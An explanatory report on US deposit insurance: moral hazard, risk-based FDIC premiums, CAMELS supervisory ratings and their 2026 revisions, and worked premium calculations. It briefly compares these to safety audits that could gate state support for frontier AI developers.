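# Risk-based deposit insurance premiums and supervisory ratings as gates to state support, for banks and for AI developers

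## Why should a bank's public support depend on how safe it is?

Deposit insurance is a public guarantee that people with money in a bank will get it back if the bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has provided it since 1934. It now covers at least $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and banks pay for it through premiums. Deposit insurance is one kind of backstop, which here means any support the state stands ready to give a firm in trouble. Supervisors grade banks for safety, and a bank with poor grades pays more for its insurance and loses access to some other kinds of help. This seems a little odd, since the bank with poor grades is the one most likely to need help.

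### How a sound bank can fail

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on demand and lends most of the money out for years. The loans earn more than the deposits cost, so the bank makes a profit if it can hold the loans until the borrowers repay. But it cannot quickly turn them into cash at full value. FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) describes what happens when many depositors want their money at once. The bank runs out of cash, then has to sell loans and bonds early at a loss. The losses reduce its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. When the capital is gone, the bank can no longer pay the depositors who are last in line. Depositors can foresee this, so even someone who believes the bank is sound has reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to.

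Deposit insurance takes away that reason, because insured depositors get their money whatever the others do. The FDIC cites account-level studies from the United States, Switzerland, Denmark and India in which insurance kept insured deposits in place.

Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 as a lender of last resort, so that a bank short of cash could borrow instead of selling its assets at a loss. On March 12, 2023, during the run after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve announced extra funding for banks, which the FDIC cites in the same 2023 review.

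Public capital covers losses as well as shortages of cash. In 1934 many newly insured banks had too little capital, and by the FDIC's account of its early years, a federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, supplied most of the money to make up the shortfall. Fifty years later regulators put together a $2 billion assistance package for Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. According to the FDIC's chronology *The 1980's*, the FDIC also promised to protect all of Continental's creditors, including depositors with balances far above the insurance limit.

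### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Rolnick (1989), in *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance*, explains it with the example of a factory. Before the owners buy fire insurance, they bear the whole cost of a fire. Afterwards, they can be a little less careful about where they leave old paint cans. In banking, the insured party and the careless party are different people. The insurance protects depositors, who then stop caring what the bank does with their money, and the shareholders can take advantage of this.

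For example, two banks each raise $90 million in insured deposits and $10 million from shareholders, and each lends out the full $100 million. For simplicity, deposits earn no interest. Each bank pays the same premium of $75,000, which is one-twelfth of 1 percent of deposits, the actual US rate from 1935. The careful bank makes loans that are certain to repay $102 million. The other bank gambles on a project that is equally likely to repay $118 million or $78 million. The average is $98 million, less than the bank lent.

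| | Careful bank | Gambling bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average repayment on $100m of loans | $102m | $98m |
| Average amount left for shareholders after depositors | $12m | $14m |
| Average loss to the FDIC | $0 | $6m |
| Shareholders' average gain on their $10m, after the premium | $1.925m | $3.925m |

The gamble destroys $2 million on average, and it still earns the shareholders twice as much as the careful loans. When it succeeds they keep $28 million. When it fails they lose only the $10 million they put in, and the FDIC pays the missing $12 million to depositors. In lecture notes on banking, Petriconi splits the shareholders' expected gain into two parts:

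gain = (value of the loans − amount lent) + (insurer's expected payout − premium)

For the gambling bank the first bracket is minus $2 million and the second is plus $5.925 million. The second bracket is a subsidy, which a flat premium lets the bank enlarge by taking more risk. (Economists also price the guarantee as a financial option, a right to hand the bank's assets to the insurer.)

Without insurance, the shareholders would lose money on the gamble on average. Depositors would get only $78 million back in the bad case, so those who wanted to break even on average would demand $102 million in the good one. The shareholders would then collect $16 million half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $8 million on a stake of $10 million.

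Real banks have more reasons for restraint than the gambling bank does. One is what Rolnick calls a protective subsidy. For decades, US rules kept competitors out of banking and capped the interest that banks paid depositors, so a banking licence was worth a great deal and few owners wanted to risk losing it. Fewer than seven banks a year failed on average between 1940 and 1979. Then inflation and new competitors, such as money market funds, reduced the value of the licence, and an average of about 92 banks a year failed from 1980 to 1988. Banks paid a flat rate for deposit insurance throughout both periods. On this account, the flat rate had always encouraged banks to take risks, but this became dangerous only once owners had less to lose.

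Evidence from thrifts, the savings and loan institutions that mostly financed homes, fits this fairly well. In one of the studies that the Chicago Fed summarised, Elijah Brewer looked at share prices when thrifts announced a move into riskier, nontraditional business. The shares of distressed thrifts rose, while those of healthy thrifts did not react.

The broader evidence is mixed. The FDIC's 2023 review lists studies that find more risk-taking under deposit insurance, studies that find no increase, and studies in which the answer depends on the economic cycle or the quality of supervision. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reported on a paper by two economic sociologists, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, whose data suggest that a bigger government backstop is associated with less dangerous behaviour. It seems safest to treat moral hazard as a real incentive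 whose strength varies a lot with capital, supervision and the value of staying in business. US Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks introduced a bill to insure non-interest-bearing business-type accounts for up to $10 million. RealClearMarkets' *How To Increase Deposit Insurance Without Moral Hazard* (2025) objected that the extra cover needs an actuarially fair premium, one that matches the expected loss.

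Adverse selection is a separate problem. If an insurer cannot tell safe clients from risky ones and charges them all the same, the safe ones overpay and leave, and the remaining pool is riskier. At the end of June 1934, in the FDIC's first year, 169 mutual savings banks withdrew from the fund, in part because many of them thought they were safer than the commercial banks and did not want to pay the same rate. The problem came up again in 1995, when most banks paid 4 cents per $100 of deposits and thrifts, which had a separate fund, paid at least 23 cents. Some thrifts found ways to move deposits into the cheaper fund, and the FDIC's *A Remarkable Turnaround*, a chapter of its official history, records the worry that the stronger thrifts would succeed and leave the weaker ones behind.

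### A price or a gate

An insurer can respond to risk by charging a risk-based premium, which rises with the insured firm's estimated risk (the FDIC calls its premiums assessments). In the example, a premium of $6 million, 80 times the flat premium, would equal the FDIC's expected loss on the gambling bank. The shareholders would then lose $2 million on average, the same amount the project wastes.

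The insurer can also refuse to cover a risky bank. A gate is a rule that grants or denies support according to a rating, a ratio or a test result. The FDIC began with one. In the last months of 1933, its examiners reviewed almost 8,000 state banks that had applied for insurance, approved 83 percent and rejected 12 percent. A capital requirement can also be a gate. Suppose the FDIC insured the gambling bank only if shareholders put up $22 million of the $100 million. Even in the bad outcome, the bank could then repay every depositor. The shareholders would bear the whole loss, and the gamble would again cost them about $2 million on average.

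Risk-based premiums and pass-or-fail safety standards are equivalent in theory but differ in practice, and the Treasury Department's *Modernizing the Financial System* (1991), in a chapter that the FDIC mostly drafted, argued for using both. A bank either meets a standard or fails it, while a premium can rise by degrees. A bank that is short of capital for a while, when raising money by selling new shares is too expensive, can pay a higher premium until conditions improve. But premiums work badly on a bank that is already weak. A premium high enough to have deterred a risky bet would probably cause the bank to fail once the bet had gone wrong, so the chapter argued for modest penalties on banks in difficulty.

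Policymakers may not enforce a rule that limits support to safe banks. Rolnick describes a policymaker who announces that large depositors will bear losses, but then protects everybody when a bank is about to fail because that looks cheaper and less disruptive. Large depositors then learn to ignore the next announcement. Rolnick reports that only 14 percent of the uninsured deposits in the 184 banks that failed in 1987 were not paid in full.

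### Measuring risk before the loss

Both remedies need an estimate of a bank's risk before it fails. Many insurers can also judge a client's conduct after a loss and refuse to pay, as a fire insurer does when an owner burns down his own factory. A deposit insurer cannot make payment depend on how the bank behaved, because depositors would then have to worry about the bank's behaviour again, and the runs would come back. Any pressure the FDIC puts on a bank to limit its risk must therefore come before the bank fails.

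Judging a bank's risk is hard. Banks make money by knowing borrowers whom outsiders cannot easily assess, so the Treasury chapter suggests that the gap between what the insured and the insurer know may be wider in banking than in most insurance. Car accidents are frequent enough for a motor insurer to learn quickly whether its rates are right, but bank failures are rare and come in clusters. The chapter cites a statistical model that used December 1983 data to mark roughly a fifth of banks as high-risk. That group included about 90 percent of the banks that failed in 1984 but only about 60 percent of those that failed in 1985. Most of the useful indicators, such as bad loans and falling earnings, appear only after the damage has begun.

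Examiners who visit a bank can see things that its published accounts leave out. But the drafters worried that if money depends on the examiner's verdict, bankers may tell the examiner less, and examiners may replace judgment with rules they can defend. Rolnick thought that even private insurers would find it too expensive to monitor banks well enough to set a fair price. He wanted shareholders and large depositors to carry more of the risk instead.

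### From the flat rate to the reform of 1991

Congress required a uniform premium rate when it created the FDIC in 1933, and for nearly sixty years the agency did not adjust it for a bank's risk. The FDIC calculated that covering depositors' losses from 1865 to 1934 would have taken about a third of 1 percent a year. Without the crisis years, the figure fell to a twelfth of 1 percent, or about 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent). This became the rate, and the FDIC justified using the lower figure by pointing to the reforms Congress had made since. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020) note in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* that banks received rebates from 1950 until failures mounted in the 1980s, after which Congress raised the rate.

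Banks began failing in large numbers again in the 1980s. The FDIC closed or assisted more than 1,600 of them between 1980 and 1994, according to the FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s*. In 1984, for the first time, it spent more on failures than it collected in premiums. Thrifts did worse, and their insurance fund went bankrupt in 1989. In the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, a former official puts the cost to the government at over $100 billion. By the end of 1991, the FDIC's fund for banks was insolvent by $7 billion.

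In December 1990, the FDIC delivered a study that Congress had requested. It recommended risk-based premiums, partly so that safe banks would stop paying for risky ones. A year later, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which established both risk-based premiums and the gate to public support in their present form. The act required the FDIC to charge each bank according to the risk it posed, and the first such premiums took effect in January 1993, at rates from 23 to 31 basis points.

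The same act created prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls through fixed levels. At the lowest level, a bank with tangible capital below 2 percent of its assets faced closure unless it recovered within 90 days. Regulators in the 1980s had often let weak institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and Congress wanted to remove some of that discretion. Congress also allowed an exception to its limits on rescues. If the FDIC's board, the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, agreed that a failure threatened the financial system, the FDIC could protect creditors whom it would otherwise have to leave with losses.

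Garnett and colleagues note that, to set premiums, the FDIC grouped banks by the same capital thresholds that trigger prompt corrective action and by their CAMELS rating, a confidential examiner's score from 1 (best) to 5. A bank's premium and its access to public support therefore depend on the same measures, so a flaw in those measures affects both. Silicon Valley Bank reported about $17.0 billion of its main regulatory capital at the end of 2022. It also had $17.7 billion of losses on bonds it had not yet sold, and the FDIC points out that the rules did not count any of those losses against the capital.

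These questions now also arise for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments support them with computing power, public contracts, and in some cases protection from lawsuits or losses. Some people propose to tie that support to a safety audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety and security practices against a stated standard. A developer with poor results would pay more for protection, or would lose the contract or the computing power. Much like a bank examiner, the auditor would have to judge the danger before a loss occurs, relying on information from the firm's own records and staff.

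## How does an examiner rate a bank?

US supervisors have scored banks on a common scale since 1979, when the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates federal and state supervision, recommended the system. It is usually called CAMELS, after the six things examiners score: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The council added the sixth in 1996 and also put more emphasis on how banks manage risk. The agencies supervise more than 8,500 institutions, from the smallest credit unions to the largest global banks, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

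### The examination

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. Smaller banks in good condition can go 18 months if their last composite rating (the overall score) was 1 or 2. In 2018 Congress extended the 18-month interval to banks with less than $3 billion of assets. Federal and state examiners often take turns examining state-chartered banks, and teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year.

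Examiners start with the accounts that every bank files each quarter. These help them decide where to look, for example if a bank's property lending has doubled in a year. They then ask for internal records such as board minutes, audit reports and lists of overdue loans. At the bank, they read a sample of loan files, test its controls and question managers and directors. A borrower who has never missed a payment looks safe in the accounts, but the loan file may show that his company has just lost its biggest customer.

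The examiners discuss their preliminary findings with the managers, and the agency then sends a written report to the board of directors. The report gives the scores and the reasons for them, and lists the problems the bank has to fix. Supervisors call the more serious problems "matters requiring attention".

The directors and senior managers learn the bank's scores, but with narrow exceptions they may not tell anyone else. One reason is that uninsured depositors might start a run the same day if a bank had to announce that its rating had fallen to 4. Secrecy may also make managers more willing to discuss problems with examiners. But depositors and investors cannot use the findings, and outsiders cannot easily check the examiners' work.

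A bank can appeal its rating. A 1994 law requires each federal banking agency to run an internal appeals process for important supervisory decisions, including ratings. The official who hears the appeal must not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision.

### Condition and conduct

Examiners score both a bank's condition, such as its capital or earnings, and its conduct, meaning how the directors and managers run it. Most of the six components mix the two. The factors in the table come from the revised text that the FFIEC proposed in the Federal Register in May 2026, which kept the same six components.

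| Component | Condition | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Amount and quality of capital compared with the bank's risks | Keeping enough capital through good and bad economic conditions |
| Asset quality | Volume of problem loans, concentration in one type of asset | Care in granting loans, monitoring them and collecting overdue debts |
| Management | | Oversight by the board, controls, audits, compliance with the law, avoidance of self-dealing |
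| Earnings | Level, trend and sources of profit | Budgeting and forecasting |
| Liquidity | Cash, assets that can be sold quickly, stability of funding | Planning for a shortage of cash |
| Sensitivity to market risk | Losses the bank would suffer if interest rates or prices moved | Measuring and limiting those losses |

Examiners score each component from 1 to 5. In the proposed wording, these scores stand for strong, satisfactory, less than satisfactory, deficient and critically deficient. A liquidity score of 1 means that the bank can reliably get the funds it needs on favourable terms, while a 5 means that it needs outside money immediately. Even the scores for condition take some judgment. A bank can hold more capital than the legal minimum and still get a 3 for capital, because the examiner compares its capital with the bank's own risks.

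A bank's conduct can go wrong long before its condition does. Suppose a bank stops checking whether its borrowers can afford their loans. It lends more, so its interest income rises, and few of the new loans are overdue in the first year, so capital and earnings look good. An examiner who reads the loan files can already see the problem and lower the scores for management and asset quality, but the earnings score may not fall until borrowers stop paying two or three years later. The Treasury chapter's criticism that most indicators appear after the damage has begun applies mainly to measures of condition.

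Conduct is harder to measure. Two examiners can disagree about whether the same board is competent, and a missing document may or may not matter. The American Banker op-ed *When it comes to CAMELS M should stand for modernization* calls the assessment of management a "regulatory black box" and contrasts it with capital, assets and earnings, which supervisors can check against financial statements and stress tests. The op-ed cautiously supports the HUMPS Act, a bill that would have the FFIEC set objective standards for every component and either reform or abolish the management score. It argues that abolishing the score would be a mistake.

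An AI safety audit would also mostly measure conduct, so the management score is the closest of the six bank scores to what an AI auditor would have to produce.

### The composite rating

After scoring the components, the examiner gives the bank a composite rating. The main points of each grade are the same in the 1996 system and the 2026 proposal.

| Composite | Meaning | Worst component score, in general | Supervisors' response |
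|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | 2 | No cause for concern |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses | 3 | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Some cause for concern, but failure is unlikely | 4 | More supervision than normal, possibly enforcement action |
| 4 | Failure is a distinct possibility unless the bank fixes its problems | 5 | Close attention, usually with formal enforcement action |
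| 5 | Failure is highly probable, and the bank needs outside help immediately | 5 | Continuous attention |

The composite is a judgment because an average would hide problems that can sink a bank. Imagine one bank that scores 3 for management and 2 for everything else. A second bank scores 1 for capital and earnings, 2 for asset quality, management and sensitivity to market risk, and 5 for liquidity. Both average about 2.2. The first bank is probably fine, and a composite of 2 would be reasonable. The second may be unable to pay its depositors next week, and a component score of 5 generally rules out any composite better than 4. (The FDIC's premium formula, by contrast, gives each component a fixed weight.)

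Under the 1996 system, examiners are also supposed to give the management score "special consideration" when they choose the composite, and they seem to have done so. The agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management score had apparently influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. This mattered a lot to banks that wanted to grow, because both the composite and the management score help determine whether a bank counts as "well managed". Such a bank can expand in certain ways without first asking its regulator.

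### Less weight for management

Regulators have recently been shifting the ratings from conduct towards condition. The Federal Reserve began with the largest bank holding companies, those with at least $100 billion of assets, which it rates under a separate system. The banks they own still receive CAMELS ratings. The separate system scores capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, with no composite score. A group used to lose its "well managed" status if any score was deficient. Since a revision in November 2025, it can keep the status with one deficient score, as long as that score is not the lowest grade. The Federal Reserve also dropped its presumption that a single deficient score would lead to enforcement action, as Cravath's *FFIEC proposes updates to federal banking agencies* notes.

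*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion of assets counted as well managed by June 2026, a sharp increase from 2024. The test became easier between those dates, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better management.

The FFIEC's proposal for CAMELS, published on May 19, 2026, would delete the instruction to give management special consideration. Examiners could still weigh some components more heavily than others, depending on the bank.

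The proposal would also make it harder to give a bank a poor management score. Examiners could generally give a score of 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness results in "material financial risk" to the bank. They could also give a 3 or worse for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets or significant violations of the law.

The council wanted to remove four factors from the management score altogether:

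- whether the bank has enough capable managers and successors for them;
- how it responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors;
- whether it is willing to serve the legitimate banking needs of its community;
- its overall performance and risk profile, which other scores already cover.

For example, the directors of a profitable bank with plenty of capital might ignore two years of warnings that the bank estimates its interest rate losses poorly. Under the 1996 system, an examiner can count that inaction against them when rating management. The proposal would remove their response to the warnings from the listed factors, and the examiner would generally have to show that the poor estimates create a material financial risk before giving management a 3.

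Under the proposal, weak risk management also could not by itself justify a composite rating of 4 or worse unless the bank's finances had visibly deteriorated or faced a material risk. The proposed composite definitions leave out managers' ability and willingness to correct problems, which the 1996 definitions include. Findings from specialist reviews, such as those of information systems or money-laundering controls, would affect the ratings only if they mattered for the bank's finances or showed significant violations of the law. Examiners could use a factor outside the published list only if exceptional circumstances or a new business practice justified it, and they would have to explain the choice in writing.

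### The argument over the proposal

Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FFIEC and is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that clear and specific factors help supervisors and banks focus on risks that could threaten a bank. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, made a similar case in an FDIC statement. He said internal controls and risk management would still count, but the ratings should focus more on fundamental financial risks and less on a bank's process for managing them. Banks also supported the idea. Greg Baer, who heads the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, said in American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul* that management had carried "undue weight" in the ratings.

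The FFIEC also expects an economic benefit. It cites research in which banks lent less after a downgrade, so fewer downgrades over paperwork could mean more credit. This seems plausible for downgrades that really were about paperwork. The analysis of 2000–2025 ratings is weaker support than it may appear, because it suggests that management had the most influence on the composite but doesn't show that it had too much. If losses usually come from bad management, a large weight could be correct.

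Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, runs the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks. He supported the proposal's general direction but thought it did not go far enough to address "double counting" in the management score. An examiner who finds that a bank has no good plan for a cash shortage can lower its liquidity score, then lower its management score for the same reason. If management then weighs heavily in the composite, one weakness has hurt the bank several times. But a bad liquidity plan may also be evidence about the people who wrote it, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

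Clifford Rossi, a finance professor at the University of Maryland who has also worked as a bank risk manager, makes the opposite criticism. In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, Rossi (2026) argues that regulators would miss clear signs of future problems if they scrutinized management less. Alix (2026), in *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, reports a related worry that banks could become less able to cope with surprises such as an IT failure or a chief executive's sudden departure. The deleted factor on successors covers such a departure quite directly.

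State regulators in California and Illinois also objected to the weaker role for management, according to Banking Dive. California's commissioner called the failure to define material financial risk "a glaring omission". The North Carolina Bankers Association also wanted a definition, because teams of examiners might otherwise apply the term differently.

The missing definition of "material financial risk" is probably the most important point in the dispute. If the term includes a danger that has not yet cost the bank anything, an examiner can still act early on bad conduct. If examiners come to think they must see losses, or something close to losses, before acting, the management score will add little to the other five. The FFIEC acknowledged some of this danger. It wrote that managers might neglect safeguards that no longer affect their rating and that the ratings might become less informative,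 but it expected these effects to be modest.

### The August 2026 rule and the final revisions

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finished a rule that uses similar language for enforcement. US law lets the agencies act against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the term. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* describes the new definition, which requires a practice to depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The practice must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, from which the FDIC covers its losses.

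The standard for a matter requiring attention is somewhat lower. Examiners can issue one if an imprudent practice could reasonably be expected to cause material harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law. For less serious problems, they can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank can ignore. So if a bank has never tested the backup for its payment system, the examiner can require a test only if the gap breaks a law or the examiner can explain, with objective facts, how a breakdown could do material financial harm. The agencies set no numerical thresholds, and they may apply a lower standard of materiality to riskier banks.

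Under this rule, harm means financial losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* points out that these are all the CAMELS components except management. Bad conduct that doesn't violate the law therefore counts only through its effect on the bank's condition. That effect need not have happened yet, so examiners have more room to act early than the definition of harm alone would suggest.

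The FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to CAMELS on December 4, 2026. The announcement confirms that the new system focuses on material risks and keeps the basic structure of the old one, but it doesn't list which of the detailed changes proposed in May survived. The council can only recommend the new system, so it takes effect at each agency when that agency adopts it. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) suggests that the reform may last longer than changes the banking agencies make on their own, because the council's federal and state members have to cooperate to revise CAMELS.

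Gould praised the final revisions and said the OCC would soon issue its own proposal, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). Until the OCC completes that process, its examiners will keep using the existing system.

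## How does a rating become an insurance premium?

A bank's premium is its assessment base multiplied by its rate. The base is generally the bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity (Sullivan & Cromwell, *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule*, 2026), which is roughly everything the bank has borrowed, from insured depositors or anyone else. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $100 million of tangible equity has a base of $900 million. At a rate of 10 basis points, it pays $900,000 a year, in quarterly instalments.

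Under the legal definition cited in the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016), a bank's rate depends on the chance that it will cause the Deposit Insurance Fund a loss, the likely size of that loss, and the fund's revenue needs. So a bank's premium can go up because the fund is short of money, even if nothing about the bank has changed.

### The formula for small banks

For banks with less than $10 billion of assets, the FDIC uses seven financial ratios and an average of the CAMELS scores. According to the FDIC, these measures help predict whether a bank will fail within three years. The FDIC multiplies each measure by a fixed number, called a pricing multiplier, and adds the results to an amount that is the same for every small bank:

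rate = uniform amount + sum of (each measure × its multiplier)

LegalFix's *Assessment pricing methods*, a copy of the regulation from before the last rate increase, gives the weights in the CAMELS average. Capital and management count for 25 percent each, asset quality for 20 percent, and earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk for 10 percent each. The copy lists the uniform amount as 7.352 basis points, but the FDIC added 2 basis points in January 2023, so the amount is now 9.352.

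The table shows how the rate is calculated for an imaginary bank with the $900 million base from above. Its examiners rated it 2 on every component.

| Measure | Bank's figure | Multiplier | Effect in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform amount | | | +9.352 |
| Weighted average of CAMELS scores | 2 | 1.519 | +3.038 |
| Leverage ratio (capital as a share of assets) | 10% | −1.264 | −12.640 |
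| Pre-tax profit as a share of assets | 1% | −0.720 | −0.720 |
| Nonperforming loans as a share of assets | 1% | 0.942 | +0.942 |
| Repossessed property as a share of assets | 0.1% | 0.533 | +0.053 |
| Brokered deposits above 10% of assets | 0 | 0.264 | 0 |
| Asset growth above 10% a year | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Loan mix index | 75 | 0.081 | +6.075 |
| **Rate** | | | **6.10** |

At 6.10 basis points, the bank pays $549,000 a year.

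Brokered deposits are those a bank gets through intermediaries, often to grow quickly. The loan mix index measures how risky the bank's types of lending have been in the past. To calculate it, the FDIC multiplies each loan type's share of the bank's assets by the average rate at which banks have written off such loans, then adds up the results. That rate is about 4.5 percent for construction loans and 0.7 percent for home mortgages.

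The composite rating then sets a floor and a cap. The Kansas City Fed gives the overall range for established community banks as 5 to 32 basis points, and estimates that community banks pay $1.6 billion a year in total. Within that range, the limits are:

| Composite rating | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 or 5 | 18 | 32 |

### What a downgrade costs

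If the examiners change all six component scores from 2 to 3 while the financial ratios stay the same, the CAMELS average rises by one and the formula adds 1.519 basis points. The rate becomes 7.62 basis points, and the annual bill rises by $137,000 to about $686,000.

A bank rated 3 on every component would almost certainly get a composite rating of 3. The floor of 8 basis points would then apply, and the bank would owe $720,000.

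| Component scores | Composite | Rate from the formula | Rate the bank pays | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 | 2 | 6.10 | 6.10 | $549,000 |
| All 3 | 2 (for comparison) | 7.62 | 7.62 | $686,000 |
| All 3 | 3 | 7.62 | 8.00 | $720,000 |
| All 4 | 4 | 9.14 | 18.00 | $1,620,000 |

The examiner's scores change the rate fairly little through the formula but a lot through the floors. At a composite of 4, the floor nearly doubles the rate the formula alone would give. If the examiner downgrades only the management score, from 2 to 3, and the composite stays the same, this bank pays about $34,000 more a year, or a third of 1 percent of its $10 million pre-tax profit.

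The bank's mix of loans can affect its premium more than its supervisory ratings do. If it moved a tenth of its assets from home mortgages to construction loans, its rate would rise by about 3.1 basis points, twice the effect of a one-point downgrade in every component rating. The FDIC can see that change in the bank's quarterly accounts without waiting for an examination.

Even the top rate is far below what an actuary would charge a reckless bank. The gambling bank in the earlier example had $90 million of deposits and an expected cost to the FDIC of $6 million a year. At the top rate of 32 basis points, it would pay $288,000 a year.

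A new rating takes effect on the day it changes, so a bank that is downgraded from a 2 halfway through a quarter pays the old rate for the first half and the new rate for the second. A small bank with no composite rating yet pays 2 basis points above the minimum. Banks can also get a discount for issuing long-term unsecured debt, because the debt's holders take losses before the FDIC does, but the discount can't exceed half of the initial rate.

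### The scorecard for large banks

Banks with $10 billion or more of assets don't use this formula. The FDIC gives each of them a performance score, which estimates how well it would cope with trouble, and a loss severity score, which estimates how much its failure would cost the fund. In the FDIC's *Assessments*, the 2010 proposal that set out the design, the performance score has these parts:

| Part | Weight | What goes into it |
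|---|---|---|
| CAMELS scores | 30% | The same weighted average as for small banks |
| Ability to withstand asset-related stress | 50% | Concentration in risky assets (35%), credit quality (35%), core earnings (20%), leverage ratio (10%) |
| Ability to withstand funding-related stress | 20% | Core deposits as a share of liabilities (60%), balance sheet liquidity (40%) |

These "stress" measures are ordinary ratios, which the FDIC calculates without simulating a recession. It converts each ratio into a score from 0 (lowest risk) to 100. In the 2010 design, most of the cutoffs for scores of 0 and 100 came from the 10th and 90th percentiles of large banks' ratios between 2000 and 2009. For concentration and credit quality, the FDIC calculates two ratios and uses the worse one. A bank can therefore score badly on credit quality if examiners have criticised many of its loans, even if most of them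 seem healthy.

The loss severity score rests on an estimate of the FDIC's potential losses compared with the bank's domestic deposits. The FDIC turns it into a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies:

total score = performance score × loss severity factor

The total can't go below 30 or above 90. A bank at 30 pays the minimum rate, currently 5 basis points, and a bank at 90 pays the maximum of 32. In between, the rate rises faster and faster:

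rate = minimum + (1.4245 × (total score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a bank has an assessment base of $50 billion and a rating of 2 on all six CAMELS components, which converts to a CAMELS score of 45. If both stress scores are also 45 and the loss severity factor is 1, the total score is 45 and the bank pays 7.5 basis points, or $37.3 million a year. If examiners downgrade all six components to 3, the CAMELS score rises to about 78 and the total score to 55. The rate rises to 10.4 basis points and the annual premium to $51.8 million. The downgrade adds 2.9 basis points, about twice what the formula adds for a small bank.

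A bank that would be expensive to close pays nearly as much. If the bank kept its ratings of 2 but had the worst loss severity factor, 1.2, its total score would be 54 and its bill would be $50.1 million.

The FDIC can also move the total score by up to 15 points in either direction for important risks that the scorecard misses. Fifteen extra points would add about $24 million to the original bill, so this adjustment can change the bill more than a full-point downgrade. Before raising a score this way, the FDIC has to tell the bank why and give it a chance to respond.

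A separate scorecard applies to "highly complex" banks, mainly large banks owned by groups with at least $500 billion of assets. It keeps the weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent but adds measures of trading risk, exposure to individual trading partners and reliance on short-term borrowing. The more a bank trades, the more its market risk counts relative to its credit quality.

The FDIC tested the large-bank measures against its own analysts' ranking of large banks by risk at the end of 2009. With data from 2006, the CAMELS average explained about 13 percent of the variation in that ranking, the FDIC's existing financial ratios explained 21 percent, and the proposed measures explained 47 percent. The improvement partly reflects hindsight, because the FDIC chose the measures that best predicted how banks had fared in the same crisis. Some commenters objected that the design was backward-looking,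 and the FDIC replied that periods of stress reveal risks that stay hidden in good years.

### From nine cells to a formula

The first risk-based system, in 1993, was much simpler. Three capital groups and three rating groups made nine cells, with these rates in basis points of deposits:

| Capital | Composite 1 or 2 | Composite 3 | Composite 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 | 26 | 29 |
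| Adequately capitalised | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Undercapitalised | 29 | 30 | 31 |

The worst banks paid only 8 basis points more than the best. Within a few years, more than nine in ten banks were in the best cell and paid the same rate.

The fund for banks reached its target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits in 1995, and the FDIC cut premiums. In 1996 Congress barred the agency from charging well-capitalised, well-rated banks while the fund stayed at the target, so most banks paid nothing for insurance from then until the end of 2006. New banks could open and grow without contributing to the fund. Brokerage firms such as Merrill Lynch moved tens of billions of dollars of customers' cash into banks they owned, and the fund had to cover these deposits without receiving premiums for them.

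A 2006 law let the FDIC charge every bank again, regardless of the size of the insurance fund. From 2007 it sorted banks into four risk categories, with rates from 5 basis points for the safest to 43 for the riskiest. It also distinguished among banks in the safest category, using financial ratios and CAMELS component scores. For large banks with rated debt, it also used their credit ratings.

The change came too late to build much of a reserve before the financial crisis. By the end of 2009 the fund had a deficit of about $21 billion, and the FDIC made banks prepay three years of premiums. Premiums were rising when banks could least afford them. The FDIC wanted the new scorecard to reduce this problem by charging large banks more when they took risks, before conditions got worse.

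The scorecards took effect in 2011, along with a new assessment base. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, changed the base from roughly a bank's domestic deposits to its assets minus its equity. A bank with $100 billion of assets, $10 billion of equity and $50 billion of domestic deposits had paid premiums on about $50 billion and now paid them on $90 billion. The law also required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings, so the premium calculation no longer used them.

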